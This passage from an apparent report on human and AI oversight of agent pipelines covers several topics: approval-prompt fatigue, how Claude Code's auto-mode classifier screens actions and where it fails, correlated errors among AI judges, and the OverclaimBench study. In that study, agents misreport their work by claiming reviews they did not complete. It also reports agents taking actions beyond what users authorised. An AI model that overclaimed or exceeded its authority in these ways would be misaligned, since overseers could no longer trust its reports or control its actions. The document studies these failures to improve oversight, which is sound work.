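Anthropic also ran an experiment to see what people miss, which an approval rate doesn't show. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text on the screen had changed.

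Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. (The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.)

The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue during the session accounts for only a small part of the failures. Testers who had seen few prompts still let about 83% of the dangerous commands through. If nobody had tired, testers would have stopped about 17% of these commands overall instead of 13.6%. Some testers may have arrived with the habit of clicking "yes", since other software shows similar prompts all day. Others may not have understood the command, or not have cared.

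The study's main limit is that the testers had little reason to care. The code wasn't theirs, so a destructive command wouldn't have hurt them, whereas a developer with a week of unsaved work might look harder. On the other hand, people are usually more careful when they know they're being evaluated. The drop over the session is also less certain than the overall rate. Each tester got only one planted command, so the early and late figures compare different people, and Anthropic doesn't report how many were in each group or how it chose when the command would appear. If fast clickers were more likely to reach 50 prompts before the command appeared, some of the drop reflects differences between the testers.

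Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and poor results for people made the new default look better. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) still agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but he wants independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files.

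In a small usability test for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a proposal for better permission prompts, only three of the 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may come from fatigue or pressure to finish the work.

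### Why people reject plans more often than actions

Users reject plans 13 times as often as single actions, but that doesn't mean they examine them 13 times as carefully.

Bad commands are rare. If one command in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer who objects to nothing else approves 99% of commands, so a 97% approval rate could reflect excellent review or no review at all. The planted command is more informative because the right answer was to refuse it. Late in a session, testers did so about 5% of the time, hardly more than the 3% of ordinary prompts that users refuse. The two figures come from different groups, but they suggest that by then the testers were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones.

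People also reject plans that contain no mistake, because they would like something else. If q and d are the chances of a serious flaw and of catching it, as in the checkpoint rule, and f is the chance that a reviewer rejects a sound plan, then

rejection rate = q·d + (1 − q)·f

With the earlier values of q = 0.2 and d = 0.6, the rejection rate is 39% if reviewers reject about a third of the sound plans. It is also 39% if they can't tell sound plans from flawed ones and reject 39% of each.

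The *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment (He et al.), which used simulated everyday tasks, gives some idea of how large f can be. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. On the three tasks where the plan was already sound, editing lowered its average quality from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. On one of the three tasks with flawed plans, editing raised the average slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.3. Participants also said whether they trusted each plan, and were scored on how well their trust matched its quality, with 1 meaning it always did. They scored between 0.75 and 0.97 for sound plans but only 0.03 to 0.27 for flawed ones, because they trusted most of the flawed plans.

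There is still good reason to expect better scrutiny of plans, because people can read them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval screens of existing products and finds that plans and side-by-side file changes give the user the most information. Most prompts show a raw command on a single line, which gives the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 problem reports, describes a prompt to run a Python setup script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Reviewers also approve a plan once, rather than answering dozens of prompts a day.

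So the 39% probably reflects a good deal of preference as well as scrutiny. To separate the two, someone would have to plant flaws in some of Claude Code's plans and compare rejection rates between the flawed and sound ones. For the heat-pump manager, though, an objection based on preference can be as valuable as catching a mistake. If she rejects "profile five distributors" because she would rather build a factory, she supplies information that her one-line brief left out.

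### Seven months of reviewing agents' code

Anthropic's testers worked for a single session. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied reviewers over months, using public records from GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to shared software as "pull requests" and reviewers can approve them, ask for changes or just comment. The study selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents between January and July 2025. It divided their 11,429 reviews into the earlier and later part of each person's record and compared the two.

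The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of people's reviews, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the reviewers whose approval rate rose most tended to cut their comments most.

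Yu, Jia and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the code was good, felt pressure to approve as the backlog grew, or stopped looking closely. The researchers rule out smaller pull requests and general leniency as causes, because pull requests didn't shrink and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. They favour the third explanation, habituation, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose.

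Better code also needs fewer comments, which weakens that argument. The agents received updates during 2025, and the study has no direct measure of their code's quality. It tries to separate the effect of reviewers' experience from changes over the year, since the agents may have improved, and finds that experience matters more. But reviewers gain experience as the year passes, so the two effects are very hard to separate. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because pull requests sat in a queue, not because people spent longer reading them.

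*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a later study involving two of the same researchers, measured the comments' range of vocabulary, information per word, references to specific code, and whether they suggested an action. None of these declined as reviewers gained experience, and the average length barely changed, from 17.6 words to 17.5. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the comments were no less substantive by these measures. This counts somewhat against the idea that people approve without reading, although someone could skim nine changes and comment properly on the tenth.

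Even in the last tenth of their reviews, these reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes they saw. This is only loosely comparable to Claude Code's 97% approval rate, because a review that only comments isn't a refusal. Still, programmers seem to have much more to say about a complete change than users do about a single command.

### Where experienced developers put their attention

The 17 developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' June 2026 interview study rarely watched their agents work. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did mostly glanced at it. They noticed trouble from side effects, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with too many turns. When an agent went off course, some found it easier to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again than to correct it midway.

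Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was workable for the developers because they had already divided the work into small pieces, which an agent finished quickly and a person could test separately. In a single-prompt pipeline, the orchestrator divides the work, and the pieces may be neither small nor testable. The interviews also date from July and August 2025, when agents did shorter jobs than they do now.

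The developers spent more effort before the run. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and argued with it about the plan. Several of them then treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. This would fail in the heat-pump run, where the agents follow the plan but the sales figure is still wrong.

They also tended to trust agents more on subjects they knew less about. One developer said he usually had to trust the model when working with an unfamiliar code library. Work therefore gets the least scrutiny when the reviewer is least able to notice a mistake later. The heat-pump manager would be in the same position with Polish subsidy law.

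The developers did pay closer attention when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code going into a larger system, while another was happy to leave an agent alone with a prototype. Experience may also change how people oversee agents. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. Someone with a high approval rate can therefore still be paying attention to something other than the prompts.

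### When asking more often makes a run less safe

If every request uses up some attention, a harmless request has a cost, because it leaves less attention for a dangerous one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this into a model. A software guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score from 0 to 100 and sends every action at or above a threshold to a person. The person's reliability at request number ℓ is

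r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of requests the person can handle before tiring. If C is 25, she catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, but her catch rate falls to half by the 50th request and is one in five from the 65th onwards.

Suppose a run has 100 actions, and one of them, equally likely to be at any position, is dangerous. If the guard sends all 100 to the reviewer for approval, the formula gives her about a 56% chance of stopping the dangerous one. If the guard sends only 40 and the dangerous action is among them, her chance rises to about 94%. Sending 40 is therefore safer if the guard includes the dangerous action more than about 59% of the time. A guard that picks 40 actions at random would include it only 40% of the time, so it would be less safe than sending all 100.

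Turan ran a simulation of this kind on 125 actions by coding agents:

| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if every action goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan measured only the guard's performance. Turan labelled the 125 actions by hand, choosing mostly difficult cases, and a language model scored the ones that simple rules couldn't settle. To let no dangerous action through, the guard had to flag nearly all the safe ones too. Three language models, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, agreed only moderately about which actions were risky (kappa 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). No human reviewer took part. As Turan says plainly, the fatigue curve is an assumption, and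 the finding that more requests can make a system less safe follows from it.

Anthropic's tester study supports the decline in Turan's model but not its starting point. The modeled reviewer starts at 100%, while Anthropic's testers started at about 17%, so sending the testers fewer requests could have raised their overall rate by at most a few percentage points. Turan's model also assumes that reviewers don't recover from fatigue when they take a break.

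Bainbridge (1983) raised similar worries in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial process control, which argued that automation can increase the problems with human operators instead of removing them. The machine takes over the routine work and leaves people to watch for rare failures, which they do badly, and they lose the practice they would need to step in. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post on the paper, quotes its passage on vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950. Bainbridge concluded from them that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Approval prompts differ a little because each one requires a response, but the response is nearly always the same. Bainbridge's point about practice applies more directly to the heat-pump manager. After two years of approving forecasts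 that she no longer builds, she may be worse at spotting a bad one.

### Better displays, fewer requests and training

Reviewers may do badly because the approval prompts are bad. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation with 80 volunteers, each of whom made 12 decisions using one of four displays. Half of the requests were unsafe. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called "report", which looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent built it from the raw invoices.

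| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

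Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people per display, the true effect could be anywhere from an unsafe approval rate 20 points lower to one 4 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, as is likely in a pipeline with many handoffs, the arrangement made no difference (7 unsafe approvals out of 30 with either display).

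Even with the barest display, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. The tasks differed in many ways, but one obvious possible explanation is that the volunteers knew their job was to approve or deny requests, and half the requests they saw were unsafe. A reviewer who sees one unsafe request a month may benefit much less from the same display. The better displays also took about twice as long to read. At 33 seconds each, 100 approvals would take the manager 55 minutes.

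Interruptions also help people notice problems, but most people still miss them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents set up to mislead them. Only 8.6% noticed a risk with a fixed notice on the screen, compared with 20% with a constant reminder and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work. The alert helped most when checking was easy, as with a search result, and least when it meant going through an itinerary or an email. Some participants who missed the problem took the warnings as a sign that the system was safe. Similarly, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a new display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but left them more confident when they missed one.

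In one study, people who received fewer approval requests also blocked fewer of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these overreached, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones. Another group first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions.

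The rules let few actions through without a prompt, because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that they had already made the important decisions. The study can't confirm this, partly because Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules. It also doesn't test fatigue, since approving all 18 actions took less than two and a half minutes on average. A few participants may simply have wanted the lounge pass. But the study does show that reducing the number of prompts doesn't by itself make people more careful with the rest.

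When an agent asks for approval may matter as much as how often it asks. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut task completion time by 13.5% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. These results don't show whether people caught more errors.

Training has the least evidence behind it. After Li and colleagues' simulated incidents, over 90% of the people who had noticed a problem with the help of a reminder or an alert said they would be more careful in future, but the study didn't check whether they were. In some scenarios, people with an IT background did worse than others. *Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals. Both seem sensible, but the paper doesn't test them.

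A company could test its own reviewers by copying Anthropic's method and occasionally inserting a harmless fake request into real runs, such as one to email the unit costs to a Polish distributor. This would give it its own value for d, the chance of catching an error, measured on people who care about the result. The fakes would also make bad requests slightly less rare, which might keep the reviewers attentive.

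## Checks made by other AI agents

A reviewer agent doesn't get tired, and it can read a whole trace in the time a person needs to read a few pages. But it may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks, and it can only catch errors that are visible in the material it receives. Its usefulness also depends on the question it is asked.

### Reviewers, judges and classifiers

Pipelines can use AI checks in three main ways.

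| Check | What it receives | What it decides | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer role inside the team | A piece of work, its task description and often the worker's notes | Whether the work is good enough to pass on | The worker revises it, usually for a limited number of rounds |
| Independent judge | The original prompt, the deliverable, the sources and the trace | Whether the evidence supports the claims | The pipeline holds the deliverable and sends the finding to the orchestrator or a person |
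| Action classifier | The user's instructions and the action an agent is about to take | Whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it | The action doesn't run, and the agent looks for a safer way or asks a person |

InfoQ (2026) describes an evaluator agent that Anthropic added to a team of agents that design web pages. The evaluator opens the live page, tries out the interface and grades it for design quality, originality, craft and functionality. The agent that built the page then uses the critique to produce a new version. Anthropic separated building from evaluating because agents often overrate their own work. This evaluator can use the actual product, while a reviewer that reads only the market researcher's notes has much less evidence to judge by. We have already seen planted errors spread through teams that included a reviewer.

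An independent judge would open the researcher's web page. Wang and colleagues estimated that a judge reading the evidence other agents ignored could have caught 74% of the failures they studied. This is harder than grading a short answer because, as *Beyond fabrication* (2026) points out, the judge has to read a long report, search a large collection of files and decide whether particular statements have support. According to *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests judges of agents that operate computers, a judge may confirm that the requested output exists but overlook an action that makes the run unacceptable. In the heat-pump run, a judge could find the report and the spreadsheet in place but miss an email that gave a distributor the company's unit costs.

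### How auto mode screens an action

Claude Code's auto mode, which replaced most approval prompts, relies on a classifier to review actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software first applies the user's rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It suspends very broad "allow" rules because they would let commands skip the classifier. Some routine actions, such as reading project files, then go ahead without review. Most others go to the classifier, a separate model (Claude Sonnet 5 by default).

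The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent could argue persuasively that a dangerous action is fine, and that a web page could contain text written to mislead the classifier. The classifier also did worse when Anthropic tried including this material. Without this material, however, the classifier can't always tell where a detail came from. For example, if an agent cancels a job using a job number the user never mentioned, the agent may have looked the number up or invented it.

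The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter either allows or blocks each action, and it leans towards blocking. If the filter blocks an action, the classifier reasons through the case before making the final decision. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5%, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also lets through more of the dangerous actions. On 52 real actions where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

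Anthropic built auto mode to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The default block list includes deleting cloud storage in bulk, changing live systems, sending sensitive data to outsiders and granting access rights. Its classifier also checks whether the user authorised the action, and anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and the classifier blocked Claude's choice of a role with full administrative control.

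Delegation needs extra checks because, inside a subagent, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task looks authorised. The classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts, then each action that isn't exempt, and finally the subagent's work and report. If it flags a problem in the final review, the orchestrator still gets the report, with a warning at the top.

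When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

An unattended run may have nobody to ask. In that case, according to Anthropic's documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. According to the older engineering post, such runs end at that point. A single-prompt pipeline will often run unattended, so the heat-pump manager can't count on repeated blocks to alert her to a problem.

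### How much it blocks

Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester experiment, while the testers refused 13.6%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. Auto mode's block rate did not change as sessions got longer. All of the commands were clearly dangerous, though, so the 89% applies to obvious cases.

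Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Seriously harmful" meant a score of at least 7 on a scale of 0 to 10, about as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database.

These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged, from accounts that had opted in to sharing data, so they don't describe ordinary use. A model graded the harm. The comparison is encouraging, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference, because people may have used auto mode for different kinds of work. The pipeline may also flag sessions in which an agent attempted something dangerous but the classifier stopped it. That would add sessions where no harm occurred to the auto mode group and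 lower its percentage.

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the classifier. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier missed 12% of them. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment it protects, which reduced the misses to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of these attacks, so the improvement didn't come only from fixing known examples.

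### When the limits of a request are unclear

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much less favourable result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old branches of code, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The user's goal was clear, but the limits on what Claude Code was allowed to do often weren't. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job" covers the user's own job but not a similar one that belongs to a colleague.

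The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode failed to block 115 of those, or 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, or about 20%.

The "89% blocked" and "81% not blocked" figures come from very different tests. Anthropic's testers saw plainly dangerous commands. In Ji and colleagues' test, the same kind of command could be right for one job and wrong for the next, so the classifier had to work out exactly what the user had allowed. Most of the misses Anthropic examined in its own tests were also errors about what the user had allowed. The classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

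Auto mode also doesn't send every kind of action to the classifier. In Ji and colleagues' test, 93 of the 253 actions fell outside the classifier's scope. This explains only part of the result, because the classifier still missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did review.

The 81% also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Tasks that involved removing stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and without them the rate would be about 64%. The test dates from April 2026 and used one model, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier, so today's rate may differ. Still, unclear limits are normal for a pipeline that works from one sentence. An agent trying to delete the company's finance folder would resemble Anthropic's test, while an agent emailing a distributor to ask for prices, when the manager had asked only for a report, would be closer to Ji and colleagues' test.

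### Safe actions and wrong reports

An action classifier wouldn't catch the figure of 500,000 heat pumps a year. Writing a number into a spreadsheet is harmless, and the manager asked for a spreadsheet, so the classifier should allow it. It also never receives the web page, because Anthropic withholds tool results from the classifier to protect it from misleading text. A judge of the report needs that page, so it has to accept the risk of being misled by it. It would be hard to design one checker that does both jobs well.

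A model that reliably blocks dangerous commands may still be a poor judge of finished work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten models to review code that agents had written for requests based on real software projects. Half of the pieces were correct, and the reviewers could write and run tests. They gave the right verdict 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

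The wrong code was probably harder to spot than average, because an agent had worked on each piece and submitted it as finished. A reviewer might do better with simple slips, but its purpose is to find the errors that the author missed.

Reliable outside information was more useful. In another experiment, agents worked through projects of 20 requests, each building on the last. When hidden tests failed, the agent was told only that verification had failed and got one chance to repair the work. This raised the share of projects completed from 51% to 59%. For the two models tested on this point, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. A checker that rejects the heat-pump report should therefore explain that the source gives 500,000 installed units, because an agent told only to "check the market size" may just return to its own notes.

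### Why reviewers repeat the author's mistakes

A reviewer that shares the author's model or inputs is likely to make some of the same errors. Giving the reviewer a different model won't help much if it still sees only the researcher's notes.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges pick the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. They then worked out how many independent judges each panel was worth:

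n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Their main panel had ten judges: five small open models, each run with two prompts. The correlation was 0.206, so the panel was worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a value of about 2.2 independent judges for a panel of nine. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have led to fewer than one.

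More accurate models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time, yet the correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges each err on 8% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.08², or 0.64%, of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on 0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92, or about 4.8%. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found that the three models erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

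Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. Errors were much less correlated (0.07) between leading models and small open ones, but weaker judges also make more mistakes. A majority vote of a mixed panel of 11 was right in 91.5% of cases, while the three leading models alone reached 93.3%. These judges were comparing short answers, so the numbers may differ for reports. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of AI judge.

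A second model can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. When a different model did one of the two reviews, they found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than this mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A lightweight outside model was no better than same-model review. The study was small, and Song, working alone, had to exclude some baseline results because their origin was uncertain.

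In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), self-review helped GPT-5.5 but added little for Claude Opus 4.7, perhaps because Claude had already checked more of its work before submitting it.

### What independence would require

Song distinguishes four kinds of independence: the reviewer doesn't see the conversation that produced the work, has no memory of earlier rounds of review, isn't subordinate to the author, and runs on a different model. For the heat-pump report, the reviewer also needs direct access to the original sources, not just the researcher's notes. This condition is probably the most important, because even a different model can't check a web page it never receives, whereas the same model might well read the page correctly on a second try.

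Someone also has to verify that the review happened. According to *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026), the system should be able to show that the reviewer received the complete material, gave a usable response and came from a separate provider, because calling another model isn't enough. Even a reviewer from a separate provider isn't guaranteed to be independent, since models from different companies share some errors.

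### What remains for people

People still set the rules. In Claude Code, users can require the software to ask before taking an action, or ban the action in every mode. They can also type "don't email anyone" into the conversation, and the classifier will treat that as a reason to block emails. But the instruction can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation, so the heat-pump manager should put her rule about outgoing email in the settings. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves.

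People also decide the cases that a checker refers to them, most of which may be false alarms. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier performs as it did in Anthropic's early tests, missing 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocking 0.4% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 actions, it would correctly block about eight and wrongly block about 40. Someone who reviewed all 48 would find a real problem in about one case out of six. That is a far better use of her attention than reading 10,000 requests, but she could still get into the habit of clicking "yes".

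Finally, people have to test the checker itself. *Bounded Loops* (2026) defines two error rates for this. The false-accept rate is the share of defective work that the checker passes, and the false-reject rate is the share of sound work that it rejects. A company needs both rates, because a checker that rejects everything has a false-accept rate of zero. To measure them, it needs examples where somebody knows the right answer without relying on the checker.

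One method is to compare each item in a random sample of approved and refused work with its sources. Ji and colleagues did something similar with the AI judge that labelled their data. A person independently labelled 50 of the actions and agreed with its labels on 44.

Random samples are less informative when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 handoffs are wrong, and the checker accepts ten of those along with all the sound ones. A random sample of 50 from the 990 accepted handoffs has only about a 40% chance of including an error. If the manager finds no errors in her sample, the error rate among accepted handoffs could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

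Planting known errors takes less work. A company could put 20 wrong figures into copies of old handoffs and count how many the checker accepts. If it accepts ten, its false-accept rate is probably between 30% and 70%. Even 30% would be too high for a figure that the whole forecast depends on. The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as installed units labelled as annual sales. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim also recommend a small set of trusted examples, which can show whether two checkers miss the same errors. Someone who knows the subject has to prepare these examples from the original sources. She can reuse them for later reports, but should repeat the test whenever the model behind the checker changes.

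## Judging the finished deliverable

When the heat-pump run ends, the manager receives a report, a spreadsheet and probably a short message describing the agents' work. The agents might report that they reviewed 40 sources, compared five distributors and checked every figure. She saw none of this, and the system that did the work also wrote the account of it. Before accepting the report, she has to check that the files meet her request, that the agents did the work they reported, and that the contents are true.

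Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. In the Polish report, the files contain everything she asked for and the researcher opened the page with the sales figures, but the market size is still wrong. In another run, every figure might be correct even though the agents opened only 12 of the 40 sources. That report could still mislead her if it said that no competitor plans a Polish factory, because the agents could have missed such a plan in the 28 sources they didn't open.

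### Whether the agents did the reported work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test of how often agents overclaim, meaning they report work that their own trace shows they did not do. This definition applies whether or not the agent meant to mislead anyone, and even if the finished product is correct.

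In each of the test's five jobs, an agent reviews a set of files and writes a one-page brief. Three jobs involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files) and a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files). Another job covers 240 mathematical proofs, and the last covers 519 planning documents from a software team. The largest set would fill only 76% of the smallest context window among the eight commercial models, so agents using those models had room to read every file.

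Software searched each trace for lines that appear in only one file. If even one such line reached the agent or one of its subagents, the file counted as "touched". This standard is very lenient, since an agent could read almost none of a file and still touch it. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files. An account counted as misleading if it falsely claimed a complete review or didn't mention that files were left untouched. The prompts had asked agents to explain how they scoped the review, so keeping the account brief was not a good reason to omit this.

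Smyth and colleagues ran each of 12 models 20 times per job, for a total of 1,140 runs after Gemini refused the three code jobs. Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and they gave a misleading account in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. This means 55% of all runs were both incomplete and misleadingly reported.

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs that falsely claimed a complete review | Incomplete runs with a misleading account of either kind |
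|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 85% |
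| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 82% |

Grok rarely made a false claim but usually didn't disclose the gap, while Opus 5 did the reverse. Fable 5 touched every file more often than any other model, but three-quarters of its incomplete runs were misleading. A user can't solve the problem by choosing a stronger model from this list.

Agents that skipped files missed more of the 15 defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, such as a backup job that reports success while failing. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, and agents that falsely claimed to have done so missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted skipping files missed even more (76.8%), but anyone who read their reports would know that some files still needed checking.

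An agent can read a file and still miss what is wrong with it. When all the evidence had reached them, agents reported only 83.2% of the defects. In the proof job, some models restated a faulty step in its correct form, then certified the proof and said they had checked it line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the models recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking what was on the page. An agent researching heat pumps could similarly expect a sales figure and read "installed in homes" as sales.

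### What delegation does to the account

Smyth and colleagues' second experiment tested the effect of using subagents, which a single-prompt pipeline depends on. They ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
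| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs (of 600) | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete runs with a misleading account | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegating to subagents clearly improved the work. Many more reviews were complete, so the number of misleading accounts fell from 276 to 183. But only 12 of the 195 incomplete reviews disclosed the gap, compared with 66 of the 342 without subagents.

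The remaining gaps were also smaller. The averages imply that an incomplete review missed about 23% of the files without subagents and about 8% with them, and an agent may be less likely to mention a small gap. Another possible reason is that the orchestrator bases its account on the subagents' reports. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges in its Opus 5 documentation that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

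It also doesn't show why agents overclaim. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards work that looks complete, because the grader often can't tell whether it is. OpenAI tried to correct this in an earlier model by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. 93.6% of the later GPT-5.6 models' incomplete runs were still misleading.

These rates don't apply directly to the heat-pump report. Five jobs are a small sample, and Smyth and colleagues made them demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. Newer models are already in use. Still, an agent that condenses dozens of web pages into one is doing similar work, and the manager has no reason to treat "we reviewed 40 sources" as evidence that the agent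 reviewed them.

### What people catch when they check a finished run

The manager could read the trace herself, perhaps with a display that makes it easier to follow. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

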